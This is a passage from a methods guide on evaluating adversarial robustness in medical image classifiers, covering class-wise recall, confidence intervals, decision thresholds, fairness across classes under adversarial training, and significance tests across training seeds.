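An attacker can also choose which wrong class the network predicts. In *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases*, targeted universal perturbations with 2% of the size of an average image succeeded almost every time, whether the target was normal, pneumonia or COVID-19. In a confusion matrix for a targeted attack, the column with the most predictions only shows which class the attacker chose. Success rates also need a baseline, which is how often the network assigns unaltered images to the target class. In the skin data of Hirano and colleagues, that is about 65% for the common mole and 10% for melanoma, so a 65% success rate would show no effect if the target were the common mole but a large one if it were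 melanoma.

Authors can publish a multi-class confusion matrix under attack if they state whether the attack was targeted, which attacks they ran and in what order. To claim a worst-case precision for class k, they need one attack that pushes images of class k into any other class and another that pushes all other images into k. Each class needs its own pair of attacks, and a single matrix can't show all the worst-case precisions because it counts each altered image in only one column.

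### Pneumonia detectors with steady sensitivity and unsteady specificity

The best evidence on how class-wise results vary between runs comes from clean images. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained nine classifiers, with three seeds each, on the Guangzhou collection of children's chest X-rays. One was a small network trained from scratch, and the other eight started from ImageNet weights. They removed duplicate files, set aside 770 validation images from separate patients, and tested on 618 images from the official test set, of which 62.5% show pneumonia. For each run, they chose the decision threshold (the probability above which the network labels an image "pneumonia") that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity on the validation images.

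The table gives means and standard deviations over the three seeds, in percent.

| Network | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network from scratch | 88.1 ± 2.7 | 51.2 ± 7.6 | 69.7 ± 3.2 |
| ResNet-18 | 96.7 ± 1.9 | 56.9 ± 3.8 | 76.8 ± 1.6 |
| VGG-16 | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 60.6 ± 4.7 | 80.1 ± 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 98.4 ± 0.0 | 67.1 ± 1.3 | 82.8 ± 0.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 96.3 ± 0.7 | 60.5 ± 2.9 | 78.4 ± 1.1 |
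| DenseNet-121 | 99.2 ± 0.6 | 55.7 ± 8.4 | 77.5 ± 4.1 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 99.4 ± 0.3 | 64.6 ± 7.1 | 82.0 ± 3.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6 ± 0.1 | 62.6 ± 4.3 | 81.1 ± 2.2 |
| Swin-T | 99.5 ± 0.0 | 62.3 ± 3.1 | 80.9 ± 1.6 |

DenseNet-121 misses about 3 of 386 pneumonia cases and raises a false alarm on about 103 of 232 normal X-rays. Its F1 score for pneumonia is still 88.0%, but a model that always predicts pneumonia would already score 76.9% on this test set.

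Specificity varied more between seeds than sensitivity did for all nine classifiers. For DenseNet-121, the standard deviations were 8.4 and 0.6 points. Part of the reason is that a sensitivity above 99% has little room to vary. The threshold probably contributes too, since each run had its own, and DenseNet-121's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, varied by only 1.4 points. Independent chance errors on 232 normal images would produce a standard deviation of at most 3.3 points, so the differences between DenseNet-121's seeds were very likely not due to chance alone, though three seeds give only a rough idea of their size.

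The low specificity may come from the data. Vangala and colleagues trained a separate classifier to tell whether an X-ray came from the training pool or the official test set. It reached an AUC of 0.898 on normal X-rays and 0.664 on pneumonia. Normal X-rays in the test set therefore look different from those in the training pool, and the networks seem to classify the unfamiliar ones as diseased.

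A standard deviation for accuracy, or even for balanced accuracy, can't replace a separate one for each class. Suppose three runs have malignant recalls of 60%, 70% and 80% and benign recalls of 90%, 80% and 70%. Balanced accuracy is 75% in every run, so its standard deviation is zero, but the first run misses twice as many cancers as the third. Runs that differ mainly in how readily they predict disease will show this pattern.

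Sahoo and colleagues' results on brain scans, from four seeds and again without an attack, show a similar pattern. Sensitivity was 83.2% ± 1.7 for glioma, the hardest tumour to recognise, and 100% ± 0 for scans without a tumour. For meningioma, precision varied by 2.1 points and sensitivity by only 0.8. These scores are somewhat inflated because the checkpoints were selected using the test set.

It is not yet clear how far this carries over to robust recall. In Cho and colleagues' five adversarially trained runs, accuracy under PGD was about as steady on the ten rarest classes as over all classes, so the spread is not always large. However, sensitivity was steady here because it was close to its maximum, and attacks lower recall, so it can vary more. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Hyperspectral Imaging Exploiting Spectral-Spatial Dependencies and Multiscale Features* (2026) uses a format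 that other papers could copy. Its main result is accuracy on tumour tissue under attack, which it reports as a mean and standard deviation over five runs, alongside overall accuracy and the mean of the class recalls.

### Intervals for small classes

Each class's recall is a proportion of n_k images, and n_k is often small. The test set of Hirano and colleagues contains 2,016 common moles but only 39 dermatofibromas. Misclassifying one more dermatofibroma lowers the recall of its class by 2.6 points and balanced accuracy by 0.37 points, about 52 times as much as misclassifying one more mole does.

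For a proportion p̂ from n images, the Wilson interval is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\;z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with z = 1.96 for 95%. Unlike the more familiar p̂ ± 1.96 standard errors, it never leaves the range from 0% to 100%, and it doesn't shrink to a point when every image is right.

*Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) is a typical example of a study with small classes. Gabriel and Yusuf trained one DenseNet-121 on 600 chest X-rays and tested it on 150 others, 50 per class, under a one-step attack at ε = 0.021. The intervals below come from applying the formula to their counts.

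| Class | Clean recall (%) | Recall under attack (%) | 95% interval under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 100 | 72 | 58 to 83 |
| Other pneumonia | 90 | 70 | 56 to 81 |
| Normal | 78 | 42 | 29 to 56 |

The attack clearly lowers recall in every class. Gabriel and Yusuf also say recall fell most for normal patients, by 36 points compared with 28 for COVID-19. With 50 images per class, the standard error of that 8-point difference is about 9 points, so the order of these two classes could be due to chance. The attack was also too weak for these recalls to count as worst cases, since overall accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.0% when the attack's budget doubled.

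Their matrix shows that the network assigned 24 normal patients and 13 COVID-19 patients to "other pneumonia", and precision for that class fell from 85% to 49%. Another attack might have distributed these patients differently.

Gabriel and Yusuf say they used Wilson intervals for overall accuracy, but the intervals they print are symmetric and match the simpler formula. For the clean images, they print an interval from 89.3% to 89.3%, but the Wilson interval for 134 correct out of 150 is 83% to 93%.

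Balanced accuracy is an average of proportions and needs a different calculation. With K classes and separate images in each, its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\mathrm{RR}_k(1-\mathrm{RR}_k)}{n_k}}$$

For model B this gives 2.4 points, compared with 1.3 for accuracy on the same 1,000 images. The 100 malignant images account for 92% of the variance, so adding benign images would barely reduce it. In a simulation study based on 24 medical tasks with 19 models per task, André and colleagues likewise found that reliable intervals require more cases for macro-averaged metrics than for micro-averaged ones.

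They note that Wilson and similar intervals are valid only for proportions. For F1 and most other metrics, authors can use the bootstrap, which draws many new test sets at random from the old one, with replacement, and recomputes the metric on each. This takes almost no extra computation under attack, because it reuses the known result for each image instead of running the attack again. Where patients have several images, authors should draw whole patients rather than single images. They should also choose the bootstrap variant carefully, since the basic bootstrap did worse than the alternatives in most settings that André and colleagues tried. If a class has no errors, every new test set also has none, and the bootstrap interval for its recall contains only 100%, whereas the Wilson interval for 50 correct images out of 50 runs from 93% to 100%.

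All of these intervals describe one trained network, so a claim about a method also needs the spread of each metric between runs.

### Combining confusion matrices over runs

Five training runs produce five confusion matrices, but a paper usually has room for only one. If the test images are the same in every run, authors can average each cell over the runs and print its standard deviation next to it. Each row of the averaged matrix still adds up to the number of images in the class, and a recall computed from this matrix equals the average of the recalls from the individual runs.

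That doesn't hold for precision or F1, whose denominators change from run to run. If one run finds 70 cancers with 180 false alarms and another finds 40 with 10, their precisions are 28% and 80%, which average 54%, but the combined counts give 110 out of 300, or 37%. It is better to compute each metric within each run, report the mean and standard deviation, and use the average matrix only to show which classes are mistaken for which. If a run never predicts "malignant", its precision for that class is undefined. Authors should say how many such runs there were, because some software records the undefined value as zero without warning.

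Adding up the confusion matrices from repeated runs also makes the confidence interval too narrow. If five runs on the same 100 malignant images give 350 correct results out of 500, the Wilson interval is 66% to 74%. For a single network, the appropriate interval is 60% to 78%, based on 70 correct out of 100, because there are still only 100 images. Adding up matrices across cross-validation folds avoids this problem because each patient appears in only one test fold and is counted once.

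A confusion matrix is more useful with counts than with percentages. Hirano and colleagues divide each row by its total, which makes recall easy to compare across classes of very different sizes, but readers then need the class sizes to calculate precision.

For ordinary image changes such as blur, Sahoo and colleagues pool the results across four classes, so a reader can't tell from the pooled figures which tumour the network stopped recognising. They treat each class in turn as positive and add up the counts. Turning the scans upside down caused 294 errors on 1,600 images. Each error counts once as a false negative for the true class and once as a false positive for the predicted one, so pooled precision and recall both equal the accuracy, 81.6%. Pooled specificity is higher, at 93.9%, because the 294 false positives are divided by 4,800 negatives. Random guessing among four equal classes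 would give a specificity of 75%.

### Decision thresholds

A two-class network outputs a probability, and a threshold determines which images are labelled malignant. Lowering the threshold detects more cancers but also produces more false alarms. Vangala and colleagues compared the usual threshold of 0.5 with one chosen on validation images and found that balanced accuracy changed by 9.0 points on average, more than the 6.0-point range across their eight pretrained networks. (They report an AUC gap of only 0.026 between these networks, but the AUCs in their main table span 0.081.) When two defences are compared at different thresholds, the difference in their results may therefore be due more to the thresholds than to the defences.

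The attack has to use the same decision threshold as the hospital. Most attack software counts an attack as successful once the most probable class is wrong, which for two classes means a threshold of 0.5. If the hospital's threshold is 0.2, an attack on an image of a cancer may stop when the predicted probability of malignancy reaches 0.45, and the hospital's system would still flag the cancer. Scoring the stored images at 0.2 then overstates robust recall, because the attack was not run against that threshold. Authors can correct this by subtracting log(t/(1−t)), where t is the hospital's threshold, from the network's raw output for "malignant" before running the attack. The most probable class then changes exactly where the hospital's decision does. For t = 0.2, this means adding 1.39 to the raw output.

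An attack that stops as soon as the model misclassifies an image also leaves AUC too high. AUC depends on how the model's scores rank the images, so finding its worst case requires pushing each score as far as the perturbation budget allows.

Authors should choose the threshold on validation images, using the same rule in every run. They should apply that threshold to both clean and attacked test images, because users of a deployed system don't know which images someone has altered. In Vangala and colleagues' study, choosing the threshold on the test labels would have raised balanced accuracy by another 8.3 points on average, a gain no clinic could reproduce.

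### X-rays with several findings

A chest X-ray can show both an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. Networks for such images give a separate yes-or-no answer for each finding, each with its own threshold and two-by-two confusion matrix. André and colleagues treat this kind of task as several binary tasks, which works well for clean images. Attacks complicate this approach because a single perturbation affects all the answers.

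Researchers can attack all the findings jointly, as *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) does with an untargeted attack whose loss covers all the original labels. This may concentrate the perturbation on whichever findings are easiest to change, so the result for any one finding is not a worst case. Attacking each finding separately gives a proper robust recall and specificity for each one, but requires 14 attacks per image on CheXpert, a large chest X-ray collection with 14 labels.

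The separate attacks also give the share of images on which all 14 answers stay correct under attack, which is the share that withstands all 14 attacks. This is because a perturbation that makes at least one answer wrong exists exactly when at least one finding can be attacked successfully on its own. The joint share can be far lower than the share for any single finding. If each finding withstands attack on 95% of the images, all 14 do so on anywhere from 30% to 95% of them, and on 49% if the failures are independent. However, the 14 separate worst cases can't be added up to give the damage from one altered X-ray, since the perturbation that hides the fluid may leave the heart finding intact.

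Attack success rates on multi-label data are hard to compare with those on single-label data. Curl and colleagues report that transferred attacks on convolutional networks succeeded in 52.8% of cases on CheXpert and 95.4% on a set of skin images. They suggest that the CheXpert rate is lower because a perturbation has to overcome several thresholds at once. That would be true only if success meant changing every answer. If changing any one of the 14 answers counted, attacks should be easier than on a task with a single answer. They also used networks with ImageNet weights and no training on medical images, so the gap is weak evidence about working X-ray classifiers. Authors who attack multi-label networks should state whether success means one wrong finding, a particular wrong finding or all of them.

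## Check whether a defence has moved errors between classes

Adversarial training usually makes a network more robust on average, but some classes gain much less than others and lose more clean accuracy. In a skin clinic, one of those classes could be melanoma. Mean recall can rise even if melanoma recall falls, so authors need to compare the results for every class with and without the defence.

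### Ten equal classes, unequal results

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and with PGD adversarial training at 8/255. They attacked both networks with 20 steps of PGD. The table gives their error rates as recalls, in percent.

| Class | Ordinary training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Change in clean recall | Adversarial training, PGD |
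|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7 | 65.2 | −23.5 | 17.3 |
| Deer | 93.9 | 79.2 | −14.7 | 25.3 |
| Bird | 93.6 | 76.7 | −16.9 | 31.6 |
| Dog | 90.0 | 73.1 | −16.9 | 33.6 |
| Frog | 94.9 | 87.4 | −7.5 | 48.5 |
| Horse | 94.8 | 90.2 | −4.6 | 53.0 |
| Plane | 96.0 | 88.3 | −7.7 | 55.1 |
| Truck | 95.7 | 90.5 | −5.2 | 57.7 |
| Ship | 96.5 | 93.6 | −2.9 | 59.2 |
| Car | 98.2 | 93.9 | −4.3 | 65.7 |

The ordinary network scored 0% under attack in every class, so adversarial training made all ten classes more robust. But the gain was 17 points for cats and 66 for cars. Cats, deer, birds and dogs also account for 69% of the total loss in clean recall. CIFAR-10 has the same number of training images in each class, so class imbalance can't explain these gaps.

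In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested whether network design or training settings explain why networks do better on some classes than others. Different ordinarily trained networks were strong and weak on much the same classes, and changing the optimiser or learning-rate schedule made little difference. Five adversarially trained ImageNet networks also resembled one another. They concluded that the pattern comes from the images, since some classes share many features with others.

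*Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (Tian, Kuang and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to six datasets. The largest gap in robust recall between two classes was 40 to 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and STL-10 (another set of photographs in ten classes). It was 80 points on ImageNet and 6 on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the paper plotted only 12 randomly chosen classes, so the full gaps may be larger. Most of these datasets are balanced or nearly so, although SVHN contains more ones than any other digit.

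### Why a harder class gives way

Xu and colleagues explain the effect with a model of two equally common classes. Each image has d features. In the easier class, every feature is normally distributed around −η with standard deviation σ. In the harder class, the features centre on +η with a larger standard deviation, Kσ, where K > 1. The best linear classifier adds up the features and a constant b, and predicts the harder class if the total is positive.

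An attacker with budget ε can shift every feature by ε towards the other class. The classifier with the lowest robust error is therefore the one that would be best for clean images centred on ±(η − ε). It gives the features the same weights as the ordinary classifier, and only the constant changes:

$$b_{\text{ordinary}}=g(\eta),\qquad b_{\text{robust}}=g(\eta-\varepsilon)$$

$$g(\eta)=\frac{K^2+1}{K^2-1}\,d\eta-K\sqrt{\frac{4d^2\eta^2}{(K^2-1)^2}+\frac{2\ln K}{K^2-1}\,d\sigma^2}$$

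Xu and colleagues prove that g increases with η. The robust classifier therefore has a smaller constant and assigns more images to the easier class. Images of that class cluster tightly around their centre, so when the attack pushes them towards the boundary, many cross it together. Moving the boundary towards the more scattered class therefore prevents more errors than it causes.

For example, with one feature, η = 2, σ = 1, K = 2 and ε = 0.5, the constant falls from 0.34 to 0.08, which gives the following recalls in percent.

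| Class | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 95.2 | 97.2 | 87.7 | 92.2 |
| Harder | 87.9 | 85.1 | 82.1 | 78.5 |
| Mean | 91.5 | 91.2 | 84.9 | 85.4 |

The mean under attack rises by half a point, but the harder class loses 3.6 points. Reporting only the mean would make this look like an improvement.

The model doesn't fully match CIFAR-10, where clean recall fell in every class. Xu and colleagues therefore add to it many weak features that help classify clean images but that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. Both classes then lose clean accuracy, and the harder one loses more.

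### Similar classes compete

With more than two classes, a class can be hard because it resembles another. For example, the network can't keep a full margin around both cats and dogs where they look alike.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, removed classes from CIFAR-10 and trained again. Without birds, cats, deer and dogs, the lowest robust recall rose from 18.8% to 50.7%. Without four of the stronger classes (cars, frogs, ships and trucks), it rose only to 19.5%. Both versions had six classes, so having fewer classes doesn't explain the improvement.

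Tian and colleagues deliberately moved errors between two classes. When they reduced the TRADES penalty term for dogs alone, robust recall fell from 43.0% to 34.1% for dogs and rose from 26.2% to 33.6% for cats. The two changes nearly cancel in the mean, so overall robust accuracy would barely change.

### Rare classes lose more

Many medical datasets contain far more healthy than diseased cases. Cho and colleagues analyse imbalance with a similar model, in which both classes have a standard deviation of 1 but one is r times as common. The best classifier then shifts its boundary towards the rare class by

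$$\frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{d}\,\eta}\ \text{in ordinary training},\qquad \frac{\ln r}{2\sqrt{d}\,(\eta-\varepsilon)}\ \text{in adversarial training}$$

A budget of η/2 doubles the shift. In this model, adversarial training makes the rare class less robust than ordinary training does. Cho and colleagues observed the same on an imbalanced version of CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where the adversarially trained network was more robust overall than the ordinarily trained one but less robust on the rare classes.

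The main experiments use a perturbation budget of 8/255. The results below are percentages, for training data in which the most common class has 50 times as many images as the rarest. AWP is a general adversarial training method, while RoBal and the new method are designed for imbalanced data.

| Method | PGD, all classes | AutoAttack, all classes | PGD, rarest class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 29.30 | 27.57 | 1.0 |
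| AWP | 32.42 | 30.35 | 0.2 |
| RoBal | 35.33 | 28.83 | 33.1 |
| Cho and colleagues | 38.85 | 34.32 | 36.9 |

AWP beats RoBal by 1.5 points under AutoAttack, but under PGD it recognises only 2 in 1,000 images of the class that is rarest in the training set. Balanced accuracy wouldn't have exposed this, because it equals ordinary accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, which has the same number of images in each class. The rarest class is trucks, the last in CIFAR-10's list. Trucks had a robust recall of 57.7% in the balanced experiment by Xu and colleagues, so a shortage of training images can greatly reduce recall for a class that is otherwise easy.

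Cho and colleagues also divided the 100 classes of CIFAR-100-LT into ten groups by frequency. RoBal was strong on the most common group but the weakest of the compared methods on the rarest. Their own method was best in every group except the most common. It trains a helper network on a balanced subset, and the main network then learns partly from the helper's predictions. Cho and colleagues correct only for the number of images in each class and leave differences in difficulty between classes to future work.

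### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to give weak classes more weight in training. After each epoch, Benz and colleagues raised the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and lowered the others. Robust recall for cats rose by about 7 points, but mean robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. In ordinary training, they also fixed the weight for cats at 100 times that of the other classes, which raised recall for cats from 83.7% to 97.0% but reduced overall accuracy from 92.9% to 60.9%. A hospital might accept some loss of specificity to find more cancers, but probably not such a large one.

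Xu and colleagues found that extra weight alone did little for robustness. When they increased the weight on deer images near the decision boundary, attacks caused fewer errors on deer, but the model misclassified more deer images before any attack. Increasing the perturbation limit ε used in training for deer worked better. Their method, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), combines both adjustments. It measures each class's errors on 300 held-out images and adjusts training for classes whose error exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance.

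Sun and colleagues' Balance Adversarial Training (BAT) instead adjusts the strength of the training attack to each image. It stops the attack as soon as the network misclassifies the image, then trains on the last correctly classified version and the first misclassified one. It also discourages adversarial examples from moving towards the same few classes.

The table compares the two groups' CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD at 8/255. All figures are robust recall percentages, and the TRADES rows use a strong penalty.

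| Method | Tested by | Mean | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | Xu and colleagues | 43.6 | 17.3 |
| TRADES | Xu and colleagues | 50.7 | 22.4 |
| FRL, 5% tolerance | Xu and colleagues | 47.3 | 30.5 |
| PGD training | Sun and colleagues | 47.1 | 18.8 |
| TRADES | Sun and colleagues | 52.6 | 26.2 |
| FRL, 5% tolerance | Sun and colleagues | 46.5 | 19.4 |
| BAT | Sun and colleagues | 55.5 | 29.7 |

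Whether a remedy lowers the mean depends on the baseline. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, FRL has a mean 3.7 points higher than PGD training but 3.4 points lower than TRADES. Its benefit to the worst class is also uncertain, because Sun and colleagues measured a worst-class recall of 19.4% for FRL, 11 points below the original result and less than one point above PGD training. Neither table gives a spread over training runs, so readers can't tell whether the 11-point gap is due to the seed or a difference in the set-up.

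BAT improves both mean and worst-class robustness. This counts against the claim in *FERD* (2025) that greater overall robustness inevitably brings large differences between classes. But BAT trains the network to make less confident predictions near the decision boundary, and Tian and colleagues found that PGD can be ineffective against such networks. The AutoAttack results in the supplement to Sun and colleagues' paper are therefore a better test of BAT than the PGD scores above.

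The trade-off is more explicit in newer methods. DAFA, described in *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025), adjusts weights and budgets to encourage trades between similar classes. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) treats the class weights as an adversary's choice during training, and proposes a score that combines average accuracy with worst-class robust accuracy. Readers still need both numbers, because the combined score can stay the same while one rises and the other falls. All these remedies require retraining, but *GF-Score* (2026) offers an audit of class differences for finished networks, which may suit a hospital that has bought one with frozen weights.

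### How far this applies to medical images

There is little direct evidence from medical imaging. Hirano and colleagues retrained Inception V3 networks on images with universal perturbations, then attacked the networks again. After five rounds, the attack changed 13.1% of predictions on retinal scans, down from 70.2%, but the network still classified about 40% of the normal scans as diabetic swelling. If the four classes were equally large, normal scans would account for about three quarters of the remaining changes.

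On chest X-rays, the share of changed predictions fell from 81.7% to 46.7%, but under this attack the network then classified most images as normal and would miss most pneumonia patients. Clean test accuracy did not change, so it could not reveal the problem. These results cover one type of network and universal perturbations, which are weaker than attacks computed separately for each image.

The mechanism seems likely to carry over from photographs to medical images, because medical classes can look very similar, as melanomas and harmless moles do, and the diseased class is often both rarer and more varied. But the size of the gaps does not carry over, nor does the prediction that the diseased class always does worse. A pneumonia detector has only one boundary, and which class does worse depends on the data and the decision threshold.

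In two-class tasks, authors should rule out a mismatch in thresholds before they conclude that a defence has harmed a class. In both theoretical models, the ordinary and robust classifiers differ only in a constant, so changing the threshold would undo the shift completely, although real networks differ in other ways too.

### A class-by-class comparison

Authors should test an undefended network, a network with plain adversarial training and the new defence on the same images. Comparing the new defence with the undefended network shows where recall on clean images has fallen. The undefended network often scores zero in every class under attack, so a comparison with plain adversarial training is needed to show which classes the new defence has weakened. A smaller attack budget, at which the undefended network still classifies some images correctly, can also reveal a class that has become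 less robust than it was without any defence.

For each class k, the change in robust recall is

$$\Delta_k=\overline{\mathrm{RR}}_k(\text{new defence})-\overline{\mathrm{RR}}_k(\text{comparison})$$

where the bar denotes the mean over training runs. Authors should report the same difference for clean recall, and give the run-to-run standard deviation of every recall. Five runs per method produce these figures without any training beyond what a comparison of means already needs.

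A comparison in Tian and colleagues shows why the attack must be strong. HE, a variant of adversarial training, beat MART by 60.7% to 58.2% under PGD. It gained 10.2 points on deer and lost 4.1 on birds. Tian and colleagues then strengthened the attack by rescaling the networks' outputs before computing the gradient. HE fell to 50.4%, below MART at 54.3%. Robust recall for deer under HE dropped from 47.9% to 23.0%, whereas cars lost only 7.5 points. The weaker attack had overstated robustness most for the vulnerable classes, so the differences between classes looked smaller than they were.

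### The worst class is a selected minimum

Worst-class robust recall is the lowest RR_k of any class. It belongs beside the mean, but picking the lowest of several noisy measurements biases it downward, just as picking the best of n runs biases a score upward. Suppose ten classes each have a true robust recall of 50% and 100 test images. Each measured recall has a standard error of 5 points, so the expected lowest is about 42%. With 100 such classes, it is about 37%. Measured recall varies more for classes with fewer test images, so these classes are more likely to come last by chance.

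Sun and colleagues report a worst-class robust recall of 6% for BAT on CIFAR-100, compared with 3% for the best of the other methods. Each class has only 100 test images, so the difference is three images, and the worst class may differ between the two methods. The result for cats on CIFAR-10 is much stronger, because Tian and colleagues tested four defences under five attacks each and cats had the lowest robust recall in all 20 combinations.

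With repeated runs, authors can report worst-class recall in two ways. They can average the lowest recall from each run, or average each class's recall across runs and report the lowest average. If two classes have recalls of 40% and 60% in one run and 60% and 40% in the next, the first method gives 40% and the second gives 50%. The first result can never exceed the second, so authors have to state which one they report. They should also name the worst class in each run.

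If a paper picks the worst class from a baseline's test results and then shows that a remedy improves it, regression to the mean will exaggerate the benefit. Authors can avoid this by identifying the weakest class on validation images, or by naming the class that matters most to patients before training. For a skin classifier, the class that matters most would probably be melanoma, even if another class has lower recall.

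## Test whether one method is more robust than another

Authors who propose a defence usually want to show that it produces more robust networks than an existing method. A significance test over the test images can't show this, because it compares two particular trained networks and treats their seeds as fixed. Retraining either network with a different seed could reverse the result. The comparison therefore needs several runs of each method and a test that accounts for the variation between runs.

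### Two networks or two training methods

The right test depends on whether the claim is about trained networks or training methods. *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* (Dietterich, 1998) lists four sources of random variation in a comparison: the choice of test data, the choice of training data, randomness inside the algorithm, and wrong labels. A larger test set doesn't reduce the variation from the training data or the algorithm's randomness.

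McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same images. Let a be the number of images that only network A classifies correctly under attack, and b the number that only network B does. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|a-b|-1)^2}{a+b}$$

and the difference is significant at the 5% level if this exceeds 3.84. Suppose researchers attack both networks on 500 images, computing the perturbations separately for each network. Network A alone withstands the attack on 45 images and network B alone on 25. A's robust accuracy is 4 points higher, the statistic is 5.2, and p = 0.02.

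A hospital choosing between these two networks has reasonable evidence in favour of A, but a research group choosing between the two methods does not, because robust accuracy can also vary between training runs of the same method. If true robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points for each method, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.7 to 3.3 points, and p becomes about 0.22.

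Dietterich recommends McNemar's test for algorithms that researchers can run only once, provided they believe the variation from training data and internal randomness is small. They cannot check this belief with a single run. For algorithms they can run ten times, he recommends five rounds of two-fold cross-validation. Each network then trains on only half of the data, which is a serious drawback for adversarial training on a small medical dataset.

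A significance test on one training run doesn't account for variation between runs, even if the training was repeated. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a comparison of leukaemia detectors, trains three deep networks with three seeds each but runs its pairwise significance tests on one seed. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) declines to test single-seed results for this reason. Where several seeds are available, it averages each image's scores over the seeds and applies a Wilcoxon test to these averages, but it acknowledges that this still doesn't directly assess variation across seeds.

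### Significant differences between copies of one method

Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*, measured how often a test over images finds a difference between identical methods. They retrained published systems for five medical tasks, each 7 or 10 times on the same data. Each system was an ensemble of 5 or 20 networks, and they retrained the whole ensemble every time. The diagnostic scores below are AUCs, and the segmentation scores are Dice scores, which measure the overlap between a predicted outline and the reference outline.

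| Task | Retrainings | Test cases | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (points) | Best minus worst (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, MRI | 7 | 300 | 89.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Pancreatic cancer, CT | 7 | 361 | 90.3 | 1.2 | 3.8 |
| Malignant lung nodules, CT | 10 | 602 | 91.3 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Prostate segmentation, MRI | 7 | 139 | 87.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Pancreas segmentation, CT | 7 | 361 | 81.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

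Averaging within the ensembles had already reduced the spread. Among the individual networks, the standard deviation of AUC was 1.0 point for prostate cancer, 2.2 for pancreatic cancer, and 1.2 or 2.4 for lung nodules, depending on the network type.

Bosma and colleagues then compared the runs of each diagnostic method with one another by paired bootstrapping, which keeps both runs' results for a case together and counts how often each run scores higher. Since the runs came from the same method, about 5% of comparisons should have had p < 0.05, but 26 of 174 (15%) did. Three had p < 0.001, about 17 times as many as expected.

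The 174 comparisons count each of the 87 pairs twice, because the one-sided test was run in both directions. The test found one copy better than the other in 26 pairs (30%), when 10% would be expected. These pairs involve only 24 trained ensembles, so the rate is less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. The result was similar for individual networks, with a difference found in 16% of 22,180 comparisons, against 15% (26 of 174) for ensembles.

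Åkesson, Töger and Heiberg (2024), in *Random effects during training*, found the same problem in segmentation. They trained nnU-Net, a framework that configures itself for each dataset, with 50 seeds to outline brain tumours, the hippocampus and the heart. On held-out images, the best seed significantly outperformed 0% to 76% of the other seeds, depending on the task. With five-fold cross-validation, the range was 10% to 38%.

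One of the two runs was always the best of 50, so these are not error rates for two randomly chosen runs. But they show what can happen when a team tests its best run against an ordinary run of a baseline. The significance test doesn't correct for the selection, so it may make a lucky seed look like a better method.

### Leaderboards after retraining

Competitions usually rank one submission per team, so the order can depend on the teams' random seeds. Bosma and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in PI-CAI, a public challenge for detecting prostate cancer on MRI. The five scores they used were 0.757, 0.752, 0.752, 0.742 and 0.740. When they retrained their own system for the same task, its score on the challenge's ranking measure had a standard deviation of 0.013, more than twice the 0.005 gap between first and third place.

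They simulated retraining all five submissions many times, and the original winner came first again only 38% of the time. The figure was 45% for a glaucoma challenge, assuming the same spread between runs. Five equally good methods would each win 20% of the time, so the winner's lead is only weak evidence in its favour.

The simulation assumes that every submission varies as much as their system did and that each published score is the method's true average. The second assumption probably favours the winner because of regression to the mean. If submissions vary less than assumed, the ranking is more stable.

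Rankings can also change without any retraining. Reinke's doctoral thesis on validating image analysis shows that rankings are typically unstable because an algorithm can win simply through the way the organisers calculate them. If a robustness leaderboard lists one trained network per method, its ranking can change with either retraining or a different calculation.

### How many published improvements could be chance

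*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 classification and segmentation papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical-imaging conference. More than 80% printed the best method's score in bold, but only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested for statistical significance.

For 43 classification and 131 segmentation papers, there was enough information to estimate the probability that the second-ranked method was really at least as good as the first. This probability exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% and 25% respectively.

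The calculation for classifiers requires the share of images that both methods classify correctly, which papers rarely report. Christodoulou and colleagues assumed 67%, the median in their own experiments on 12 medical tasks. Suppose two methods have accuracies of 75% and 74% on 500 images, the median size of the test sets. With the 67% overlap, only the first is correct on 40 images and only the second on 35. Without prior evidence for either method, the probability that the second is at least as good is 28%. With 4,000 images, it falls to about 5%, which agrees with their finding that a 1-point improvement needs a test set at least eight times the usual size.

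The 86% is the share of papers whose claim has more than a 5% chance of being false. It is not the share of claims that are false, because a claim with a 6% chance of being false is probably true.

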